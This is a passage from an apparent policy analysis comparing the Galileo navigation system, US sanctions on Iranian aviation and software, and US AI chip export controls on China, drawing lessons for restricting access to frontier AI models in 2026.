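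So the degraded signal seems to have mattered less than American control of the system. The test cannot separate fear of denial from industrial ambition, because Clinton's decision removed neither. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the mere possibility of denial was enough to drive allies and rivals to build alternatives. This is probably too strong for Europe, where several of the governments whose support Galileo needed were thinking mainly about the market.

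Galileo took much longer and cost much more than planned. In 1999 the Commission estimated the cost at €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion. By late 2000 the estimate was €3.25 billion, with full service due in 2008. In 2007 negotiations with the companies due to run the system were still going on, and the European Parliament was worried about progress (European Commission, 2007). Galileo opened its first services in December 2016, more than 17 years after ministers approved the initial phase in June 1999. By then it had cost around €10 billion.

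### A second navigation system and a second AI developer

Some of that money paid for protection against failure. American officials had agreed in the 1998 talks that two independent systems would be more robust than one. If GPS fails, a ship whose receiver also uses Galileo can still find its position, which helps American ships as much as European ones. But the second system also reduced US control somewhat. A 1995 report for Congress and the Defense Department, quoted by Lembke, warned that the US military might find foreign navigation systems harder to control or counter in wartime.

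A second frontier AI developer can also give users a fallback, as OpenAI did for the EU's cybersecurity agency while the agency waited for Mythos 5. But each additional developer adds a set of weights that spies could steal and a service whose safeguards might fail. Competition between navigation systems mostly pushes operators to make their signals more accurate and reliable, but competition between AI developers may also lead to the rushed releases that Anthropic warns about.

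The added danger would depend on the developer. A company that trailed well behind the leaders, kept its models closed and let government institutes test them would put little pressure on other developers and add much less risk than one that matched the leaders and published its weights.

AI users are also harder to reassure than GPS users. The US government could buy satellites that lacked the feature for degrading signals, but a developer can always withdraw a closed model. Giving an ally the weights would solve that problem, but the developer could then no longer monitor how the model is used.

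Allies needed about six years to put an ITAR-free satellite into orbit and 17 to start Galileo's services, so Washington had time to change its policies before it lost many users. A company, by contrast, can switch AI models within weeks. Few countries can train a frontier model of their own, so most that lose trust in American suppliers because of restrictions will probably turn to existing rivals.

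## Sanctions on Iran: aircraft parts and software

The United States has imposed sanctions on Iran since 1980 over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, support for terrorism, the nuclear programme and human rights abuses. The sanctions are meant to change the government's behaviour and deny it military technology, but they also cover parts for passenger aircraft and much ordinary software. The US government made exceptions for some things that keep people safe, but these often restored little access because the licences were narrow or slow to obtain, or because companies would not use them.

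### How Iran kept its aircraft flying

In 1995 President Clinton barred American companies from selling Iran aircraft, engines or parts. The ban also covers American parts that are already abroad. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo on the Civil Aviation* (2006) describes how a European airline cannot resell most of these parts to Iran, and a European repair shop cannot fit them to an Iranian airliner. According to Akin Gump's *Cleared for Takeoff*, exporting a foreign-made aircraft to Iran also requires a US licence if controlled American content exceeds 10% of the aircraft's value. An Airbus with American engines can exceed that limit.

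Iran's airlines mostly kept old aircraft in service. The average Iran Air plane was nearly 33 years old, compared with about 15 at Delta, 11 at Royal Jordanian and 9 at Qatar Airways, according to the American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024). More than half of Iran's aircraft were idle for lack of parts. Iran International reports that the share was about 60% for passenger aircraft and that airlines strip some planes for parts to keep others flying.

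Iran has also smuggled in parts and even entire aircraft, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. Iran International reports that some planes make an emergency landing in Iran and then join an Iranian fleet. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Aviation Accidents Aren’t Caused by U.S. Sanctions* argues that Iranian fixers, many of them officials or their relatives, prefer smuggling because it pays higher commissions.

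Russia was the main alternative supplier. In July 2009 two Russian-made airliners crashed in Iran within ten days, killing 184 people. Specialists interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s regulators seen as factor in crashes* did not think the aircraft were inherently worse than Western ones, but others said that the training, support and parts that came with them were much weaker. According to PBS (2009), after crashes that year many passengers cancelled their flights and took trains, or buses on hazardous roads. Aviation statistics would not include any deaths on those roads.

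### The 2005 report

In 2004, Iran complained about the embargo to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. The member states could not settle the matter, and outside experts visited Iran in April 2005. Iran presents the experts' report as ICAO's own, but Khanlari writes that the Iranian government commissioned it from Canadian researchers. Iran also chose which passages to quote in its 2006 paper, so the report is more useful for the specific faults it lists than as a neutral verdict.

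The US government had refused Boeing a licence to modify the struts on five 747 cargo planes, so their operator, Saha Airlines, would have to fly them unmodified. The approach radars at Tehran and Shiraz, made by the American company Raytheon, were running on one of their two channels for lack of parts. Iranian pilots could not train abroad on an American company's simulators for the Falcon 20, the aircraft Iran used to calibrate its airports' landing systems. Air France, Lufthansa and Emirates also flew to Iran, so weak radar put foreign passengers at risk as well as Iranians.

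The report is less convincing on whether sanctions have caused deaths. It mentions a Saha Boeing 707 whose landing gear broke in April 2005, killing a child, and warns that similar accidents are likely while maintenance is restricted. But Boeing had stopped building 707 airliners decades earlier, and the quoted passage does not show that a lack of parts caused the failure.

### Accident rates

From 1997 to 2017, Iran had 1.89 deaths per million passenger journeys, about five and a half times the rate of 0.34 in the rest of the world, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *For Iranian Passengers, Old Planes and Few Parts Make Air Travel* (2018). Iran accounted for 6% of the world's accidents but 0.6% of its journeys. The death rate depends heavily on a few large crashes, and accidents in 2009 alone killed 189 people. The embargo was in force for the whole period, so the data don't allow a comparison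 of Iran with and without it.

One possible comparison is with Russia, which has a large fleet and bought Western aircraft freely until 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) calculates that deaths per passenger were 2.3 times higher in Iran than in Russia, using data for 2021, and 18 times higher in Russia than in the United States. But it also reports that no Iranian airline had a fatal accident in the three years to September 2023, so the ratio must include something other than airline crashes in 2021 and is a poor guide to the safety of Iran's airlines.

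Russia lost access to Western parts in 2022, but its safety record did not dramatically worsen that year, according to Russia Matters. Accident rates per million departures fell, although the figures combine Russia with other post-Soviet countries. One year is also too short for much wear to accumulate, whereas Iran's fleet had decades to accumulate it.

More recent Iranian figures provide little evidence about parts. The Civil Aviation Authority of Iran's *National Aviation Safety Plan 2024–2026* (2024) reports 242 deaths in commercial aviation from 2016 to 2023. Of these, 176 died when Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The other 66 deaths equal the toll of a single crash, on Mount Dena in 2018.

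### Pilots, regulators and the state

Official investigations usually blame the crew. When an airliner ran off the runway in January 2020, investigators faulted the pilots for a fast, unstable landing with a tailwind, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 in Bandar-e Mahshahr*. In the Mount Dena crash, the crew had descended below the safe altitude in bad weather. The investigators listed sanctions only among the background conditions, and noted that the aircraft lacked a system to warn pilots of deteriorating performance. An embargo makes such equipment harder to get, though an airline may also neglect to install it.

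IranWire's *Iran’s Aviation Crisis* reports that the aviation authority tends to blame accidents on the pilots, who have often died. Even where a pilot did make the mistake, sanctions may have contributed by limiting simulator training.

Iran's government and regulators also had serious failings, many of them unrelated to US sanctions. Regulators withdrew the licence of Aria Air because its fleet was outdated, then let it restart under a slightly different name. One of its planes caught fire on a runway in July 2009, killing 16 people. An airline official told the Los Angeles Times that well-connected companies could get around the rules. The government also held fares down and pressed airlines to fly unprofitable routes to please members of parliament, which left less money for maintenance.

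ICAO's audits support part of this criticism. Adineh (2023), in *USOAP CMA of I.R. Iran Audit 2018 to Audit 2022*, reports that Iran met 59% of the requirements for overseeing aircraft operations, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 78%. Airline staff earned at least twice as much as the inspectors who checked their work, so the authority struggled to keep qualified people. Iran did better than its neighbours on accident investigation, meeting 87% of the requirements compared with their 65%.

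Sanctions and bad government may also make each other worse. The cross-country study *Do sanctions spell disaster?* argues that companies under sanctions lose revenue and spend less on safety. Democratic governments have a stronger incentive to prevent those cuts, because voters can remove politicians after a disaster. The study finds that sanctions increase accident damage only in non-democracies, a pattern that Iran fits. The embargo probably did make flying there more dangerous, but nobody has shown by how much.

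### Licences for aircraft safety

US rules allow exports for aviation safety if the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) approves each one. According to Iran's 2006 paper, OFAC considered applications only for parts going into American-made aircraft, which left out an Airbus that needed an American component. The 747 struts were for an American aircraft, but Boeing was still refused.

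The United States eased its restrictions during the nuclear negotiations. OFAC's *Statement of Licensing Policy* (2014) promised favourable treatment for safety work, including on Iran Air's planes, but excluded other blacklisted airlines. Khanlari considered its six-month window inadequate. According to the law firm Katten, OFAC could license sales of whole aircraft as well as parts and repairs once the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and two companies soon received permission to supply Iran Air. Very few of the planned purchases went through, partly because international banks still considered Iran too risky, according to the Washington Institute. The United States left the deal in 2018 and revoked the looser policy, but the older case-by-case rule remains.

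The Washington Institute puts much of the blame on Tehran, saying it often hesitated to apply for licences out of hostility to the United States and because its airlines also served military purposes. But airlines that did apply might not get a timely answer. The head of Syria's national airline, which faced similar American controls, complained that licences for parts had once taken weeks but now took months, or that applications came back without action, according to a diplomatic cable published by Scoop. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, a US Treasury official said that Iranian aircraft could be inspected and repaired outside Iran, but this helps only aircraft that are fit to fly there.

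The lack of a licence can also affect other countries' safety. Iran told ICAO in *Unilateral Decisions Effects on International Civil Aviation and Global Air Navigation Plan* that a missing licence had disrupted the height monitoring of its aircraft. This monitoring checks that a plane holds the altitude its instruments show, and the safety of every plane nearby depends on that.

### GitHub, app stores and cloud services

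The same sanctions also affected Iranian programmers. In July 2019 GitHub cut off users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from private projects and paid accounts, but left public projects open. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that the restrictions were based on location and residence, not nationality, and that the company did not believe the law allowed it to warn users in advance. Owners could regain access to a private project by making it public.

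GitHub applied for a licence and restored all its services in Iran in January 2021. It said that making its case to the US government had taken two years. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and could afford lawyers and wait that long, but a small software company would probably have kept Iran blocked.

Other companies had already restricted Iranians' access to their services. In 2017 Apple removed Iranian apps, including the ride-hailing service Snapp, from its App Store. Google blocked its App Engine cloud service in Iran. That block prevented Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from evading Iranian censors by disguising its traffic as Google's, as it had done in other countries.

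### Why companies refuse lawful business

Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company refuses business that sanctions allow. Suppose Iranian customers would bring in $10,000 a year, checking that each is lawful would cost $50,000, and a mistake could lead to a fine of millions. The company would lose money by serving them even if all of them were innocent. US sanctions law strengthens the incentive to refuse them because a company can face civil penalties for a violation it did not intend.

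Blocking users by crude signals such as IP addresses also affects people whom the sanctions do not cover. In December 2018 the workplace messaging service Slack closed accounts that it had linked to sanctioned countries by IP address, including some belonging to people who had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for a similar reason, because it could not reliably separate permitted users from forbidden ones.

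McDonald and colleagues measured such blocking in *403 Forbidden* (2018) by requesting 10,000 popular websites from 177 countries. They looked for blocking by site operators rather than government censors. Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the highest rates. Finance sites were especially likely to block these countries. Many of those blocks may have been legally required, so the study measures lost access better than overcompliance.

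### Unofficial copies and missed updates

People who can't use an official app store may download apps from elsewhere, and those copies may contain malicious code or never receive security fixes. Iranians rely heavily on local app stores. In 2020 the website Comparitech and the security researcher Bob Diachenko reported the best-known leak, in which 42 million records of Iranian users of the messaging app Telegram were exposed online. Telegram said the records came from unofficial versions of its app.

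But people used the copies mainly because Iran's own government had blocked Telegram in 2018. The leak is good evidence that blocking a service can push people towards a less safe version, but it does little to show that American sanctions did so. No study seems to have compared how quickly Iranians and others install security updates while isolating the effect of sanctions.

### The general licences for communication tools

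The US kept its wider sanctions on Iran, but the Treasury tried to protect ordinary internet users with a general licence, which any company that meets its terms can use without applying. General License D, issued in 2013 and replaced by D-1 in February 2014, allowed exports to Iran of messaging software, antivirus programs, mobile operating systems, app stores and tools for evading censorship.

Apple, Google, Slack and GitHub restricted Iranian users while D-1 was in force, partly because of how D-1 was worded. It covered "personal" communications, and a provider often can't tell a personal message from a business one. It also covered exports to Iranians more clearly than the hosting of Iranian-made products such as Snapp.

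On 23 September 2022, while Iran's government was restricting the internet during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the Treasury issued D-2, which dropped the requirement that communications be personal and added social media, video calls and the cloud services that support such tools. D-2 addressed real obstacles, including the kind that had stopped Signal, but there is no good public measurement of how many companies restored access because of it. Iran's censors also block many of the services that D-2 permits, so an American company's return may help only people who can get around the censorship.

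### Whether the benefits justify the cost

The case for the aviation sanctions is that Iran's airlines also serve its military. Ottolenghi (2017) told Congress that hundreds of flights, mostly by commercial airlines, had carried military support to Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. If the embargo grounded enough airliners to significantly reduce those flights, it could have prevented more deaths in Syria than it caused in Iran.

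Adineh puts Iran's air traffic at 28 million passengers a year. If sanctions explained the entire gap between Iran's historical death rate and the world's, they would cause roughly 43 deaths a year at that level of traffic. The true figure must be lower, because Iranian aviation had many other problems. The benefit of the embargo is harder to estimate. It did not stop the flights to Syria, which began by 2011 and increased in 2015. A government short of parts can save the ones it has for the flights it cares about most. Nadimi (2019), in *How Sanctions Are Affecting Iran’s Airline Industry*, found that the sanctions caused delays and made planes harder to acquire, but that the industry still earned revenue for the government.

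A sanctions lawyer quoted by Zawya (2011) said that American officials wanted to make Iran Air's planes inoperable, but that the airline might fly them anyway with inadequate substitute parts. Iran Air denied knowingly flying unsafe aircraft.

### Exemptions for AI models

An exemption for foreign hospitals in a future order on AI models could fail in the same way. If Lutnick's first letter in June 2026 had exempted foreign defenders, Anthropic would still have had to decide that evening which customers qualified, with criminal penalties for mistakes. It might well have shut the models down anyway. A hospital that used the model through a cloud provider could also lose access if the provider did not trust the exemption, just as Signal's users lost access because of another company.

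A list of approved organisations removes much of that uncertainty, because the government takes responsibility for deciding who is on it. Commerce used such a list for Mythos 5 two weeks later. But a list leaves out any clinic that nobody thought to include, and applications can take months. A general licence covers such a clinic automatically, if a developer can check the licence's conditions, such as whether the account belongs to a registered hospital.

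Once a part is inside Iran, Boeing can't see whether it goes into a passenger plane or a military transport. The developer of a closed AI model, however, can monitor how an exempted hospital uses it and withdraw access if someone misuses the account, so a government can grant broader exemptions for closed models than it did for aircraft parts.

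## US chip controls on China since 2022

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China to slow the training of Chinese AI models. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, usually can't see who uses them after a sale. The controls have lasted four years against a capable rival, so they are the best available test of the case for denying countries access to frontier AI. Chinese developers are short of computing power but still release strong models a few months after American developers do.

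### The 2022 and 2023 rules

In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter, of the kind it later sent Anthropic, requiring licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. General rules followed on 7 October. They covered the whole country because, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the armed forces draw on the best commercial AI, so a ban on military buyers alone would achieve little.

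The 2022 rule restricted only chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data very fast with other chips. Large training runs need both, because thousands of chips constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and sold it legally in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying too heavily on link speed and underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

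In October 2023 BIS closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the earlier rule. The new test ignored link speed, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. It relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay just under a TPP threshold of 2,400.

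| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Restricted since August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | BIS has considered licences case by case since January 2026 |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave Chinese companies a legal way to buy H200 chips, which have almost seven times the processing performance of the H20. The rule caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

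### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have sorted nearly every country into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have bought chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained largely barred from buying them. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with more available to companies that met security conditions.

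An exemption for small orders let a buyer receive chips with up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That limit would have covered most universities.

The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted any model less capable than the best open one. BIS thus accepted that withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one.

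The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The rule that removed those provisions took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It came days after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

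The new rule narrows but does not abandon BIS's old position that remote use is not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Because the licence requirement applies to the physical chip, the rule avoids some of the legal problems with the June order on Fable 5, which treated use of a model as an export.

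"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take just over five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, which 760 chips could supply in about five months. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but still allows training smaller models or adapting existing ones.

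Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to know how many will lose their Chinese customers.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* doubts the military argument for restricting rented computing, arguing that no company linked to China's military would put sensitive data on a foreign cloud. This seems right for running a military system, but a developer could train a general model abroad on public data and bring the weights back to China. The essay also predicted that US chip policy would keep blocking progress on international AI safety rules. The US and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, so the controls have not prevented limited cooperation.

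### Evidence of a computing shortage

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same power. US controls on chipmaking equipment probably explain part of this gap, though Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without them.

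The comparison covers only two sites. It doesn't show how much computing China has in total, or how much its companies rent elsewhere.

Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having used less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while American rivals could devote large amounts to research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

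Such statements can also be a way to excuse falling behind or to argue for lifting the controls. But DeepSeek gave its explanation in a technical report that other researchers would read closely, and all three accounts agree. American companies say much the same. The Cairo Review reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing power. Clark's view is weaker evidence because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls.

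Chinese models remain several months behind the best American ones. The controls may have contributed to this lag by causing a chip shortage, but American companies also had a head start and more money. The controls applied to every comparable Chinese developer, so nobody can measure how large the lag would have been without them.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, the scale of smuggling was very large. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per installed chip that Woodward and Rogoyski use, $7.5 billion would buy 150,000 to 250,000 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. Indonesian officials who raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary found unused server racks with the chips missing, according to Ang, which suggests nobody had ever installed them. The raid does not show where the chips went.

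Renting access to chips was easier, and for years it was generally legal. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese company, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. The shortage therefore developed despite a large gap in the controls, and the effects of the November rule will show how much that gap mattered.

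China has also made progress with its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the US controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at the less advanced 14 to 16 nanometres. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' requests is easier than training a frontier model, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for months. But using Huawei's chips to answer requests can free Nvidia chips for training.

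China has sometimes turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. The obvious motive is to guarantee customers for Huawei. A country desperate for computing power would be unlikely to do this, so the Chinese government must think the shortage is bearable. China has also chosen some of the shortage itself since 2025, which makes the effect of the US controls harder to isolate.

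### What efficient training shows

DeepSeek's V3 is the standard example of a good model built with little computing power. Its final training run would have cost about $5.6 million if DeepSeek had rented the chips, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than using the usual 16-bit numbers.

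DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the chips that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell through the gap in the 2022 rule. Chatham House treats DeepSeek's success as a sign that developers are adapting around limits on hardware, but V3 is at least as much evidence that the rule was badly drawn as it is that chips don't matter. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too. Better methods help a developer reach a given level of performance sooner, but a rival that adopts them keeps its advantage in computing power.

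A rough calculation suggests that something else is also at work. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, as in the estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a developer with 7% of a rival's computing would need about 31 months to match a given model through better methods alone:

log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.07) × 8 months ≈ 31 months.

Estimates of the actual lag range from three to nine months. The calculation is crude, partly because American companies don't devote their largest site to training a single model. But its result differs enough from these estimates to suggest that Chinese developers have more usable computing power than the Horinger comparison implies, or gain a great deal from distillation, which chip controls don't restrict.

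### Whether the controls led to open weights

The controls may have made misuse harder to monitor by pushing Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. The argument is that a company with few chips can't serve millions of customers itself. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies elsewhere supply the computing power, and the developer still gains a reputation and outside improvements to its software. ByteDance, which is thought to have more computing power than other Chinese developers, has kept its main Doubao models closed, which is consistent with this explanation.

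The timing fits less well with the idea that chip controls led Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the US chip controls of October 2022. Most other Chinese developers began publishing weights in 2023, after the controls but also after the American company Meta had made open weights popular with Llama. Meta had plenty of chips, as did Mistral, a French start-up that published weights without facing any chip controls. Baidu faced the same controls as its Chinese rivals but kept its main models closed until June 2025, after DeepSeek's free models had become very popular.

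These cases suggest an ordinary commercial motive. A developer that trails the leaders can't charge much for a closed model, and foreign customers may hesitate to send their data to China. Releasing the weights for free gets around both problems and attracts programmers who build on the model. Liang told 36Kr that publishing also helps DeepSeek recruit, and that the advantage of closed technology is temporary. Chip scarcity probably strengthened these motives but is unlikely to have created them.

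Better evidence would come from how companies respond when their chip supply changes. If developers that receive many H200s start to withhold their best weights while similar developers without them continue to publish, scarcity was probably an important reason for open releases. If both groups keep publishing, competition for users is the better explanation. This comparison needs company-level data on chips, which few developers disclose. China's proposed licences for open releases would also complicate it, because a company might withhold weights to please Beijing.

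Even if chip scarcity led Chinese developers to release open weights, lifting the controls might not reduce misuse. Developers might keep more models closed and monitor their users, which would raise b, the share of attempts that the substitute blocks. But they would also have more computing power to train stronger models, which would raise c, the substitute's success rate. Copies of the older open models would still be available.

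### Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who will use them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales.

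The reason for including Brazil is unclear. The rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion there (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará, as the most likely explanation. In *Data center no Brasil*, the columnist Edney Souza also points to a Ceará data centre for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. If that is the reason, the rule on rented computing might have dealt with the site without requiring licences for the whole country.

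The rule could delay Brazilian researchers. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing is planning a public supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced chips, as part of a programme worth about 1 billion reais. Queiroz notes that the rule treats public institutions the same as private companies. Even with an approved budget and a chosen supplier, the laboratory could have to wait for a US licence that an American company building a data centre nearby would not need.

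Malaysia has more money at stake. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), and projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk. The government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026), and its trade minister told operators to comply. But on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms while rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

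Anwar can admit Chinese investors but can't supply them with Nvidia chips. They could try Huawei's, but Huawei has few to spare, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips could itself breach US export rules. The other governments have been more accommodating. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for re-exporting American chips to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Singapore and Indonesia were reviewing the rule's effects on industry.

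Most researchers and companies in these countries can still rent chips, including from American-owned data centres nearby. They face a new obstacle only if they want to own chips. A local AI company trying to buy them may face delays and legal fees, and some suppliers may avoid small customers because of the paperwork.

Owning chips matters more for a hospital or ministry that wants a fallback in case the United States cuts off its access to American models. Running Kimi K3 on its own computers takes at least 64 chips. If those are H200s, they total about 1 million TPP, far below the 26.9 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted each year. BIS removed that exemption in November with the rest of the rule, so a Brazilian ministry now appears to need a US licence to buy the hardware.
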